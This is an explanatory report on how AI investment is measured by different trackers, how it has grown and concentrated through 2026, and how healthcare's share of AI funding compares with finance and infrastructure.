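# Investment in AI across industries and the adoption of AI in healthcare

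## What counts as investment in AI, and what counts as adoption?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that works out from its input what to predict, write, recommend or decide. Investment is the money that investors put into companies that make AI. Adoption is the use of AI by hospitals, banks and other organisations, which either buy it or build their own. Published statistics cover both, for example the dollars raised and the share of firms using AI. These statistics come from different sources and mostly describe different organisations, so anyone who wants to know how far AI has spread in an industry such as healthcare first needs to know what each figure counts.

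### Four flows of money

Most AI companies start with private funding. They sell shares to outside investors and spend the cash on engineers, computing and sales staff. Funding for young private companies is called venture capital (VC) and comes in rounds. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes these rounds in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. A seed round pays for a prototype, a Series A round for early growth, and Series B and later rounds for expansion abroad, new products or computing capacity. A round of $100 million or more is called a mega deal. Private equity firms, which usually buy into more mature businesses, also fund AI companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), combines both sources in a widely used count of private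 investment. It covers venture capital and private equity funding of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, though the report's appendix gives the starting year as 2015.

Acquisitions and public offerings transfer ownership of companies. In an acquisition, a buyer takes more than half of a company; a smaller purchase is a minority stake. In a public offering, the company sells shares to the public. Stanford HAI adds all of these to private investment and calls the total corporate investment, although much of the money never reaches an AI developer. If a maker of hospital software buys a startup for $300 million, the cash goes to the founders and their early backers. OECD.AI's methodological note *Preqin data* explains that the OECD excludes mergers and sales of existing shares between investors from its counts for this reason.

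The accounting firm KPMG reports acquisitions and public listings as "exits", the points at which early investors can turn their shares into cash. Its figures are easy to misread because KPMG (2026) counts a listing at the value of the whole company just before the offering. A company worth $10 billion that sells $1 billion of new shares therefore adds $10 billion to the total.

Capital expenditure (capex) is a company's spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips inside them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a few others use profits and borrowed money to build data centers, then rent computing capacity to AI developers. No startup sells shares in the process, so databases of funding rounds don't record this spending, and Stanford HAI reports capex separately. Adding it to private investment would count some dollars twice. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the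 Claude models, spends part of its investors' money on rented computing, and the computing provider puts that rent into its next data center. Capex also includes assets other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the sums in press releases are often only plans. The partners in Stargate, a data-center venture that includes OpenAI and SoftBank, announced that they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

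Ordinary firms pay for AI out of their own budgets. A hospital pays for a subscription to ambient documentation, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. It also pays people to connect that software to its electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds patient records, and pays for the hours doctors spend learning to use it. A bank pays the staff who build its fraud models. None of this spending involves a sale of shares, so funding databases miss it. Our World in Data republishes the Stanford series, adjusted for inflation, in *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), and warns that the series underestimates world spending on AI because it omits internal research, capital expenditure and public funding.

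It is hard to know how much AI investment venture capital figures leave out. The OECD cites one experimental estimate, built from national accounts, that companies and governments in the European Union put more than twice as much into AI-related assets in 2023 as venture investors put into AI firms worldwide. The method is new and the estimate may change considerably, but it would have to be far too high for this spending to be small compared with venture capital.

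### The trackers

Organisations that publish reports on AI investment often get their figures from a separate tracker, an organisation that compiles funding deals into a database. Stanford HAI uses Quid, a data-analysis company that searches more than eight million company profiles. Quid takes its deal records from Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills gaps with data from Crunchbase. The OECD uses Preqin, a British firm that collects data on private equity deals, funds and managers. A laboratory at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia processes Preqin's records before the OECD analyses them.

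KPMG's quarterly *Venture Pulse* uses data from PitchBook, a database of private companies and their investors. Its latest edition covers the third quarter of 2026. PitchBook also publishes reports under its own name, as does Crunchbase, which news agencies often quote. CB Insights says it gets about 70% of its data from software that reads documents and the rest from investors' submissions. Rock Health tracks only digital health, meaning companies that sell software or connected devices for health and care.

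Two reports that agree are not always independent evidence. Quid fills gaps in its data from Crunchbase, so an error in a Crunchbase entry can also appear in Stanford's figures, which draw on Quid.

### How a funding round becomes a statistic

Wrenfield, an invented company that sells ambient documentation to clinics, announces a Series B round of $40 million. In its press release, it does not mention that $8 million of the sum is a loan, or that the investors will pay $12 million of it only if Wrenfield signs up enough clinics by December. Many of the richest startups raise money in such tranches, according to Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026), so the announced sum can exceed the money received for some time. Other companies announce a round without disclosing the amount. About 6% of the private funding events that Stanford HAI lists for 2025 have no disclosed amount, and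 the OECD fills such gaps with a median value in some of its online data.

The deal enters a tracker's database when the tracker's software picks up the press release or the venture firm sends in the details. A Preqin record holds the company's name, country, founding year and description, the date, stage and amount of the deal, and the investors and their countries. Each tracker has its own rules for which deals to include. PitchBook includes deals that mix debt with equity, so the loan does not disqualify Wrenfield. It excludes money that a startup receives as part of an accelerator, a training program for new companies. If a private equity firm had been the only investor, PitchBook would usually have classed the round as private equity growth, which KPMG leaves out.

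The next step is to decide whether Wrenfield is an AI company. Quid searches business descriptions and websites for four terms: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning". Wrenfield is included because it advertises an "AI scribe". If its website had offered only "natural language processing for busy doctors", Stanford HAI's figures would have missed it. The OECD's figures would still have included it, because *Preqin data* lists more keywords, including techniques and fields of application. The OECD also uses Preqin's own categories, and it aims to include companies whose products rely significantly on AI.

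Both methods classify whole companies rather than individual projects, so all $40 million counts as investment in AI, including the part that pays for salespeople and office rent. If a firm that has sold dictation software since 2016 rewrites its website this spring to mention AI, its old funding rounds could be counted too.

Choosing an industry label also takes judgement. Preqin has 228 industry labels, which the OECD groups into 20 categories. Wrenfield would probably go in "Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology", but "Business processes and support services" would also be plausible. In KPMG's charts of PitchBook data, it would be either healthcare services or software. The OECD puts model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral under "IT infrastructure and hosting", so money invested in the supplier of Wrenfield's language model may never be labelled as healthcare, even if it ends up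 improving a doctor's notes.

Trackers keep revising their figures after publication. In June a small fund mentions a $2 million seed investment it made in Wrenfield three years ago, and the tracker adds it to the figures for that year. Such late entries are routine. A Crunchbase report that CryptoRank (2026) reposted notes that seed funding amounts rise significantly after a quarter ends, and PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* warns that constant adjustment of old data makes editions hard to compare. KPMG tries to account for late reporting by adding to its deal count an estimate of the deals that investors have yet to confirm. In December Wrenfield misses its target, so the investors keep the last $12 million. The $40 million figure can be corrected only if someone hears about this. Trackers make so many decisions in turning press releases into charts that they can easily publish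 different totals for the same year.

### Investment and adoption

Investment is money put into companies that sell AI in the expectation of future use, while adoption is the purchase and use of AI now. Wrenfield's funding round is evidence that some investors think clinics will want its product, but it is very weak evidence of how many doctors use the software now. Measuring that requires asking doctors or checking usage logs.

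An adoption rate is the share of firms, organisations or people who say they use AI, in answer to a specific question about a specific period. The rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau asks firms about their AI use every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The consultancy McKinsey, whose results Stanford HAI reprints, asks organisations once a year whether they use AI in at least one business function. A hospital group with a single chatbot in its billing office can truthfully answer yes, as can one that uses AI in every department. McKinsey also asks how far each organisation has got, on a scale from experimenting through piloting to full-scale use, and those answers are more informative.

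A country's AI investment figures don't show how many of its people use AI. The United States attracts far more private AI investment than any other country, but one comparison reported by Stanford HAI ranks it 24th in the share of people who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), at 28.3%. A survey in the same chapter found that 56% of US adults use it, so the exact rank deserves little weight.

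An industry can attract heavy investment with little adoption, or wide adoption with little investment. Drug discovery can absorb large sums for years before a medicine reaches a patient, and the software's users are a small group of laboratory scientists. One very large funding round can raise an industry's investment for the year without adding a single user. Conversely, a clinic whose doctors consult a general-purpose chatbot has adopted AI, but the investment in the chatbot is counted under infrastructure. If an established supplier of health records pays for a new AI feature out of revenue, or a bank builds its own model, use rises but the trackers have no deal to record. A cheap tool can also spread through thousands of practices after one modest funding round.

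Investment and adoption affect each other. Sales to hospitals help a company raise its next funding round, which pays for salespeople to reach more hospitals. Still, it is safer to treat investments as investors' forecasts, some of which will be wrong, than as an early measure of use.

### What "healthcare" may include

Hospitals and medical practices mainly buy AI, and few of them ever raise venture capital. Insurers can use AI to process claims. Digital health companies, of which Wrenfield would be one, sell software and connected devices to hospitals, insurers, employers or patients. Medical device makers build AI into scanners and monitors. Drug discovery companies use AI to look for molecules that might become medicines, and any customers they have are mostly pharmaceutical firms.

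Some published investment figures separate drug makers from companies that sell to hospitals, while others combine them. *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (Chauhan, 2025), for example, reports Crunchbase's figure for healthcare and biotech as a single sector.

| Publisher | Source of deals | Healthcare labels |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Preqin | Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology (one category) |
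| Stanford HAI | Quid | Medical and healthcare; pharmaceutical; biotech |
| KPMG | PitchBook | Healthcare services and systems; healthcare devices and supplies; pharma and biotech |
| Crunchbase, in Chauhan | Crunchbase | Healthcare and biotech (one sector) |

The OECD counts a company that designs drugs with AI as healthcare, while Stanford HAI can classify it under pharmaceuticals or biotech. The OECD has no separate category for health insurers, so a startup that sells health insurance could fall under either healthcare or "Financial and insurance services".

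Adoption statistics use yet another definition of healthcare. In the US industry classification, which the Census Bureau uses, hospitals, medical practices and nursing homes share a sector with social services such as child day care. Drug and device makers count as manufacturers, and health insurers count as finance companies. So the claim that healthcare attracts a lot of AI investment but makes little use of AI may rest on comparing the funding of biotech companies with the survey answers of dental practices and day-care centers, which are almost entirely different firms.

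## How much has investment in AI grown, and how concentrated is it?

Annual corporate investment in AI grew about fortyfold between 2013 and 2025, from $14.6 billion to $581.7 billion, according to Stanford HAI. That is an average of 36% a year. Inflation explains little of the growth, since US consumer prices rose by less than half over that period. Investment passed $100 billion in 2019, more than doubled in 2020 and reached $360.7 billion in 2021. It then fell for two years before rising sharply again. More than a quarter of all the investment from 2013 to 2025 came in 2025.

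The table gives the last five years in billions of dollars. Minority stakes and public offerings make up the rest of each total.

| Year | Corporate investment | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 175.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | 121.4 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 82.3 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 92.2 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 214.4 |

### The 2021 peak, the slump and ChatGPT

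Total investment in AI fell by $160 billion, or 44%, between 2021 and 2023. Most of that drop, $93 billion, came from lower spending on acquisitions of AI companies. Private investment, which pays for engineers and computing, fell by $41 billion, or 28%.

The OECD links the peak to the COVID-19 pandemic. Total venture capital investment passed $800 billion in 2021, partly because investors backed remote work, online communication and telemedicine, and investment in AI companies rose and fell with the rest of the market. This explanation is plausible for venture capital, but it doesn't cover the $175 billion that buyers spent on acquiring AI companies that year, because the OECD's figures exclude acquisitions.

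Total investment in AI kept falling for another year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Venture funding for generative AI companies rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023, according to the OECD, but this was too little to offset the fall in acquisitions and in funding for other kinds of AI. Stanford HAI, which evidently defines generative AI more broadly than the OECD does, counted $170.9 billion of investment in it in 2025, nearly half of all private investment in AI.

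Estimates differ on how far AI investment in 2025 exceeded its 2021 peak. Stanford HAI's figure for private investment was 2.4 times its 2021 level, while the OECD's figure for venture capital had only recovered to about its 2021 level, at $258.7 billion compared with $257.3 billion. Venture funding for other fields fell by more than two thirds over the same four years, to $168 billion. That decline accounts for a good deal of the rise in AI's share of all venture capital, from 30% in 2022 to 61% in 2025.

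### The first nine months of 2026

Stanford HAI's series ends with 2025. Crunchbase has quarterly figures for 2026, but its 2025 total for AI, $211 billion, is well below Stanford HAI's figure for private investment that year. It therefore makes sense to compare the 2026 quarters only with earlier Crunchbase figures.

The figures below are Crunchbase's, in billions of dollars. The AI amounts for the first two quarters come from AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, a running estimate on a news site. The first quarter's overall total comes from Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog. The third-quarter figures come from International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

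| Quarter of 2026 | All venture funding | AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 300 | 242 | about 80% |
| Second | 205 | over 143 | over 70% |
| Third | 159 | 102 | 64% |

AI companies raised about $488 billion in nine months, 2.3 times as much as in all of 2025. CB Insights counted almost the same sum from its own data, $495.5 billion out of $698.3 billion in total venture investment, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The number of AI deals fell by 21% from a year earlier, to about 8,200, while the amount invested nearly tripled.

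Venture investment of all kinds reached a record $330.9 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). The previous record was $210.8 billion, in the last quarter of 2021. Startups raised $189 billion in February alone, and 83% of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the self-driving taxi company Waymo, according to Crunchbase data reported by Lazarus (2026) in *February was the biggest month in venture history*. Those three companies' February rounds made up about half of the world's venture funding for the quarter.

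Total funding fell 25% from the second quarter to the third, according to International Business Times. The table's figures give a fall of only 22%, presumably because Crunchbase raised its second-quarter total to about $212 billion after first publishing it.

The fall is weak evidence about demand for AI companies in general. Dina (2026) reports in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years* that North American funding fell 35%, mostly because OpenAI and Anthropic raised no new giant rounds. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic $30 billion in the first and $65 billion in the second. Subtracting those rounds gives a rough estimate of funding for all other AI companies: $102 billion in the first quarter, at least $78 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third.

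Large rounds also became more common in the third quarter. In the first quarter, 14 companies in AI and other fields raised at least $1 billion each. That number rose to 16 in the second quarter and a record 27 in the third, International Business Times reports. The third quarter's biggest rounds were $5 billion each, for the data company Databricks and the AI developer Safe Superintelligence.

### A few very large deals

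Most AI funding rounds are small, but the largest ones account for most of the money. Of the 5,505 private investment events that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, 4,464 were under $50 million and only 28 were above $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024. In the OECD's data for 2025, the average AI deal was $35.8 million, but the median was $5 million. Mega deals accounted for 73% of the money, and the top five alone accounted for nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the total.

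The gap between the average and the median has since widened. CB Insights' average for startups of all kinds rose from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million in the first nine months of 2026, while the median rose only from $3 million to $3.4 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $227 billion in those nine months, about a third of all venture funding and 46% of AI funding.

Private investment in AI rose by 127.5%, from $151.5 billion in 2024 to $344.7 billion in 2025. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025. If Quid counted the whole sum in its 2025 total, that total would be $304.7 billion without the round, and the growth would be 101%. The average deal would shrink from $66.5 million to $58.8 million. The median would hardly move, because removing one of more than 5,000 deals shifts the midpoint by half a place.

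The date of OpenAI's $40 billion round affects the 2025 growth rate even more than the amount does. OpenAI announced the round on March 31. Had it done so three months earlier, the money would have counted for 2024, and growth in 2025 would have been 59%. This is a good reason to distrust any single year's growth rate, especially as rounds get bigger. OpenAI's $110 billion round in early 2026 exceeds all the private investment that Stanford HAI counted for 2023.

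### Where the companies are

US companies received $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in 2025, which is 83% of the world total. Chinese companies came second with $12.4 billion and British ones third with $5.9 billion. The US had 1,953 of the 3,499 companies that raised money for the first time, or 56%. Its share of the money is higher because American rounds are larger. Funding in the US grew by 160% that year, against 32% in China and 7% in Europe.

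The US share is somewhat lower in the OECD's venture capital data, at 75%, with 6% for the European Union and 5% each for China and the United Kingdom. US investors supplied about 56% of the money in deals where the investor's country is known.

Both trackers probably understate China's investment. Stanford HAI warns that Quid leaves out government guidance funds, which the state sets up to invest for both profit and policy goals. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Quid records for China since 2013. The two sums together are still less than half of the $757.3 billion that US companies have raised privately since 2013.

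California received $218 billion of AI investment in 2025, which was 76% of the US total and 63% of the world's. Colorado was a distant second with $19 billion, and more than half of the states received less than $100 million each. The state data are incomplete, but the missing data could not plausibly change the ranking. California's lead comes partly from a handful of companies, with OpenAI's $40 billion making up 18% of the state's total.

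AI funding in smaller countries depends even more on single deals. The OECD found that three rounds worth $6.7 billion made up about half of the United Kingdom's AI venture funding in 2025. Dina reports that European startups raised $25 billion in the third quarter of 2026, their best quarter in four years, and that four companies took close to 40% of it.

### Capital expenditure by the large technology companies

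The large technology companies spend similar sums on data centers and equipment. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital expenditure of $376.1 billion in 2025 and $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which adds up the cash spending in their filings. The 2026 figure nearly matches the $488 billion of AI funding that Crunchbase counted for those months. AIAIAI.FYI's running total of capital expenditure and private funding since January 2025 stood at $1.78 trillion. That total double-counts money spent on rented computing and assumes that the current quarter will match the last one.

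| Company | Expected capex for 2026, in January | Expected capex for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

These forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly scoreboard (Fitzgerald, 2026), and total $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald's count for the first three quarters, over $515 billion, is slightly higher than AIAIAI.FYI's, probably because of finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft includes them in its headline figure, whereas a count of cash spending excludes them.

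The four companies' filings do not separate AI data centers from other data centers. Doing so would be hard, because one building can train a language model, store family photos and run an airline's bookings. Past spending gives a rough estimate of AI's share. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of the four companies and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. If their other needs had stayed at the 2020 level, AI would account for about three quarters of the 2025 total. The true share is probably lower, because ordinary cloud computing has grown too. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centers such as memory chips.

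Computing capacity is expensive even relative to very large funding rounds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a computing campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, slightly more than OpenAI raised in its 2025 round.

For years the large technology companies could cover such costs out of their earnings, but Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending in 2026 to exceed $800 billion and, for the first time, their combined operating cash flow. They are turning to leases, joint ventures and private lenders to fund the rest.

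Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, was already negative in the third quarter by about $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the results. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left, though it had spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. Factors other than AI also contributed to the shortfalls. Alphabet, for example, paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Union and built up stocks of the chips it sells.

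### The effect on US output

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Harvard economist Furman (2026) estimates that the data center buildout has raised US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces, by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom has also made shareholders richer, so they spend more. Including this extra spending, the GDP gain is about 0.6%, and unemployment is about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman got these figures by running the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom.

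The effect is small mainly because most of the investment is spent on imports. GDP counts domestic production, so statisticians add investment and subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on foreign chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by the $4 billion that pays for American builders, land preparation and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two thirds of the cost of a typical campus to computing equipment, so one would expect a large import share.

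The Federal Reserve's response takes away some of what remains. The US economy was already near full employment with inflation above target, so in the model the extra demand leads to higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing.

Other published figures look much larger. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software, only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman said at the time that the economy would probably still have grown without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown more, but people often quoted the figure as if there would have been no growth. The 92% is a share of recorded growth, while the 0.3% compares the economy with one that had no AI buildout. The 0.3% is closer to what most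 people want to know, but it depends on a model.

Using the accounting approach, Federal Reserve economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points to annualized growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and their parts subtracted 0.45 points. An annualized rate is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's growth continued for a year, so 0.73 points is less than 0.2% of GDP in the quarter itself. This makes the estimate easier to reconcile with Furman's 0.3% than it first appears.

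Furman's estimate may still be too low. Furman notes in *What If?*, a page describing the simulations, that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its builders fitted it to data from calmer times. The estimate also covers only the demand that the boom creates, not any gain from workers using AI to produce more. Carollo and colleagues find that these productivity gains have been small so far, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably has older causes.

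## Which industries has the money gone to?

Between 2012 and 2022, makers of self-driving cars and other transport technology raised more venture capital than any other group of AI companies. Since 2023 the most money has gone to companies that supply AI models and computing capacity. Funding for healthcare AI companies rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, fell, and then partly recovered. It is now far higher than before the pandemic, but its share of the total is lower than in 2021.

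### Vehicles, medicine and infrastructure

AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles raised $147.4 billion from 2012 to 2022, according to the OECD, and 94% of it went to firms in the United States and China. In 2020 alone they raised $19 billion, about a quarter of all AI venture capital that year, according to an earlier OECD study reported by VentureBeat. Investors expected AI to ease problems such as the shortage of truck drivers. Self-driving car companies also need a lot of capital because each has to equip a fleet and train its own driving software for years before it can sell many rides.

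In the OECD's category for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology, venture funding for AI companies rose from about $8 billion in 2019 to $25 billion in 2021. It fell to about $12 billion in 2023, as governments ended their pandemic policies, and recovered to $20 billion in 2025.

The third wave is much larger. AI companies in "IT infrastructure and hosting", which includes model developers, raised $47.4 billion in 2024 and $109.3 billion in 2025. Those two years account for 61% of the category's total since 2012. The 2025 figure is about three quarters of what the vehicle companies raised in eleven years.

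Money has since returned to self-driving cars, at least to one company. Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals*, which reports PitchBook's data. That is twice what Stanford HAI counts for all autonomous-vehicle companies in 2025.

### The breakdown for 2025

Stanford HAI divides private investment in AI into 25 focus areas. The table lists the ten largest, then the smaller ones in healthcare or finance. Shares are percentages of the $344.7 billion total.

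| Focus area, 2025 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | 143.2 | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | 31.6 | 9.2% |
| Internet of things | 14.6 | 4.2% |
| Medical and healthcare | 11.8 | 3.4% |
| Pharmaceutical | 10.6 | 3.1% |
| Cloud computing | 10.3 | 3.0% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 8.4 | 2.4% |
| AI agents | 8.0 | 2.3% |
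| Autonomous vehicles | 7.9 | 2.3% |
| Robotics | 7.8 | 2.3% |
| Fintech | 6.5 | 1.9% |
| Biotech | 4.8 | 1.4% |
| Accounting and finance | 2.6 | 0.8% |
| Twelve other areas | 40.8 | 11.8% |
| In no listed area | 35.7 | 10.3% |

The last row is what remains of the total after subtracting the 25 areas, which add up to only $309 billion. Stanford HAI advises reading the first row as a sign of growing investment in the foundations of AI rather than as a precise measure, because it combines several kinds of company. OpenAI's $40 billion round makes up 28% of the first row if Quid counted it there in full.

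Even so, the estimate of the category's size is fairly reliable. Stanford HAI and the OECD both put it at 42% of the money, although they use different databases and definitions. Adding data management, cloud computing and semiconductors ($4.4 billion) would raise the share of general AI technology to 55% in Stanford HAI's figures.

### When healthcare came first

Healthcare has led Stanford HAI's ranking before. In 2019, autonomous vehicles ranked first and medical technology second, especially cancer drugs and therapies, according to a presentation by Daria Mehra of Quid summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) ranked "Drugs, Cancer, Molecular, Drug Discovery" first for 2020 with $13.8 billion, about 4.5 times its 2019 figure and roughly a third of all private investment in AI. Autonomous vehicles came second with $4.5 billion. The economist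 Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2021) that the pandemic was part of the reason, and that machine learning had helped researchers find possible drugs and develop vaccines.

Stanford HAI then changed its focus areas, so the 2020 figure is not comparable with later ones. The next table uses the figures that Stanford HAI published at the time, in the 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026 editions of its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*. Amounts are in billions of dollars, with shares of all private investment in brackets.

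| Year | Largest area | Medical and healthcare | Fintech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data management and cloud, 12.2 | 11.3 (12.1%) | 10.3 (11.0%) |
| 2022 | Medical and healthcare, 6.1 | 6.1 (6.6%) | 5.5 (6.0%) |
| 2023 | AI infrastructure, research and governance, 18.3 | 4.2 (4.4%) | 2.1 (2.2%) |
| 2025 | AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, 143.2 | 11.8 (3.4%) | 6.5 (1.9%) |

Medical and healthcare raised the most AI investment in 2022, despite raising little more than half of its 2021 total, because investment in the other leading areas also fell. The totals for the five years from 2017 to 2021 are better evidence of its lead. It raised $28.9 billion over that period, ahead of data management with $26.9 billion and fintech with $24.9 billion.

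Buyers also paid large sums for medical AI companies in those years. Microsoft agreed in 2021 to buy Nuance, which sells dictation software to doctors, for $19.8 billion, and Siemens bought Varian, a maker of radiotherapy machines, for $17.2 billion. Together the two deals were worth more than three times the private investment in medical and healthcare AI that year. Both count as corporate investment, so the table doesn't include them.

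Healthcare ranked first in 2022 partly because the list of areas had no row for model developers. Anthropic's $580 million round carried only general labels such as "machine learning", which matched none of the 25 areas. Together, the areas covered $56.4 billion of the year's $91.9 billion in investment. The 2024 edition added the infrastructure row, which immediately ranked first. Investment in model developers did grow afterwards, from $18.3 billion in 2023 to $143.2 billion in 2025, but the change in first place between 2022 and 2023 was partly due to the new row.

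The labels also exaggerate healthcare's decline. The 2021 list had no separate rows for pharmaceuticals or biotech, but its areas add up to the full total, so drug companies must have been included somewhere, most likely under medical and healthcare. If so, the 2021 figure should be compared with all three health rows for 2025 combined, which means healthcare's share fell from 12.1% to 7.9%, rather than to 3.4%.

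### Healthcare's share and finance's share

The three health areas raised $27.2 billion in 2025, or 7.9% of private investment in AI. The OECD's figure is $20 billion, or 7.7% of AI venture capital. *Q2 2025 AI VC Trends* (Zabelin, 2025), which uses PitchBook's figures, reports $14.8 billion, or 7.2%, for the twelve months to June 2025. The dollar amounts differ a lot, partly because the trackers define healthcare differently, but the shares are close. Healthcare probably gets 7% to 8% of the private money going into AI.

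Finance has raised less than healthcare. In Stanford HAI's count, fintech and accounting together raised $9.1 billion, a third of the healthcare figure and 2.6% of the total. PitchBook counted $7.1 billion for AI in financial services in the year to June 2025, or 3.4% of its total. That was down 46% from the year before, while healthcare's funding rose by 14%. In 2021 and 2022, fintech raised almost as much as medical and healthcare.

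An industry loses share whenever its funding grows more slowly than the total, even if it is growing quickly. The OECD's figures for healthcare show this well:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, drugs and biotechnology ($ billion) | 25 | 12 | 20 |
| All AI venture capital ($ billion) | 257.3 | 123.6 | 258.7 |
| Healthcare's share | 9.7% | 9.7% | 7.7% |

Venture capital funding for AI in healthcare fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, but healthcare's share of all AI venture capital did not fall, because the total also halved. From 2023 to 2025, healthcare funding grew by two thirds while the total more than doubled, so healthcare's share fell by two percentage points. Healthcare would have needed about $25 billion in 2025 to keep its 9.7% share.

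Healthcare's share is larger if infrastructure is left out. AI companies in all other industries raised $149.4 billion in 2025, and healthcare's $20 billion is 13.4% of that. The same calculation with Stanford HAI's figures gives 13.5% for healthcare and 4.5% for finance. Leaving out only OpenAI's $40 billion round would raise healthcare's share from 7.9% to 8.9%.

Healthcare's share of AI funding outside infrastructure has probably risen slightly since the pandemic. The OECD's brief doesn't give the infrastructure figure for 2021, but it describes infrastructure funding as jumping to $47.4 billion in 2024, so the 2021 figure was presumably lower. If so, companies outside infrastructure raised at least $210 billion in 2021, and healthcare's $25 billion was at most 12% of that, compared with 13.4% more recently.

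### Has infrastructure taken money from other industries?

One explanation of the shift is that investors have moved their money from companies serving particular industries to infrastructure. PYMNTS's *AI Soaks Up Record VC Dollars, Leaving Other Industries on the Sidelines* gives roughly this explanation. It describes AI platforms as having plenty of cash while companies in healthcare, mobility and climate wait longer for deals.

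The other explanation is that general-purpose models now do work for which an industry once needed its own AI companies. In 2019, a startup that wanted to summarize patient records had to collect medical text and train a language model on it. Today it can rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and spend its money on adapting the product for hospitals. Investors have still paid for the model, but trackers count that money under infrastructure. According to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026), PitchBook makes a similar argument about startups in general. It says AI coding tools make software cheaper to build, and founders can start from an existing model instead of training their own.

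The timing counts against the first explanation. Funding for AI companies outside infrastructure fell from at least $210 billion in 2021, by the estimate above, to less than $112 billion in 2023. (The 2023 total was $123.6 billion, and infrastructure, the largest category, must have raised more than healthcare's $12 billion.) But that fall came before the big increase in infrastructure funding. During that increase, funding for the other industries rose too, by at least a third between 2023 and 2025, though it might have risen even more without the competition.

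PitchBook separates "horizontal platforms", which are general-purpose tools such as language models, from "vertical applications", which are products for a particular sector. Zabelin reports that in the year to June 2025, funding for horizontal platforms grew by 259% to $101 billion, while funding for vertical applications grew by 38% to $71.5 billion.

The 38% figure overstates investment in vertical applications. PitchBook counts Scale AI as an industrial application, although its main business is preparing training data for model developers, and Meta invested $14.3 billion in it in June 2025. Excluding that deal, funding for vertical applications grew by only about 11%.

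The gap between horizontal platforms and vertical applications has varied widely since then. In the last quarter of 2025, vertical applications raised more than any other segment, according to PitchBook's *2025年第四季度人工智能风险投资趋势*, and PitchBook suggested that a broader rebalancing might be starting. In the first quarter of 2026, horizontal platforms raised $197 billion and vertical applications $22 billion, as Crowdfund Insider reports. The shift toward horizontal platforms came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which together raised $172.6 billion of the $197 billion. OpenAI's round had reached $122 billion by the time it closed. All other horizontal platforms together raised about $24 billion, only slightly more than vertical applications did.

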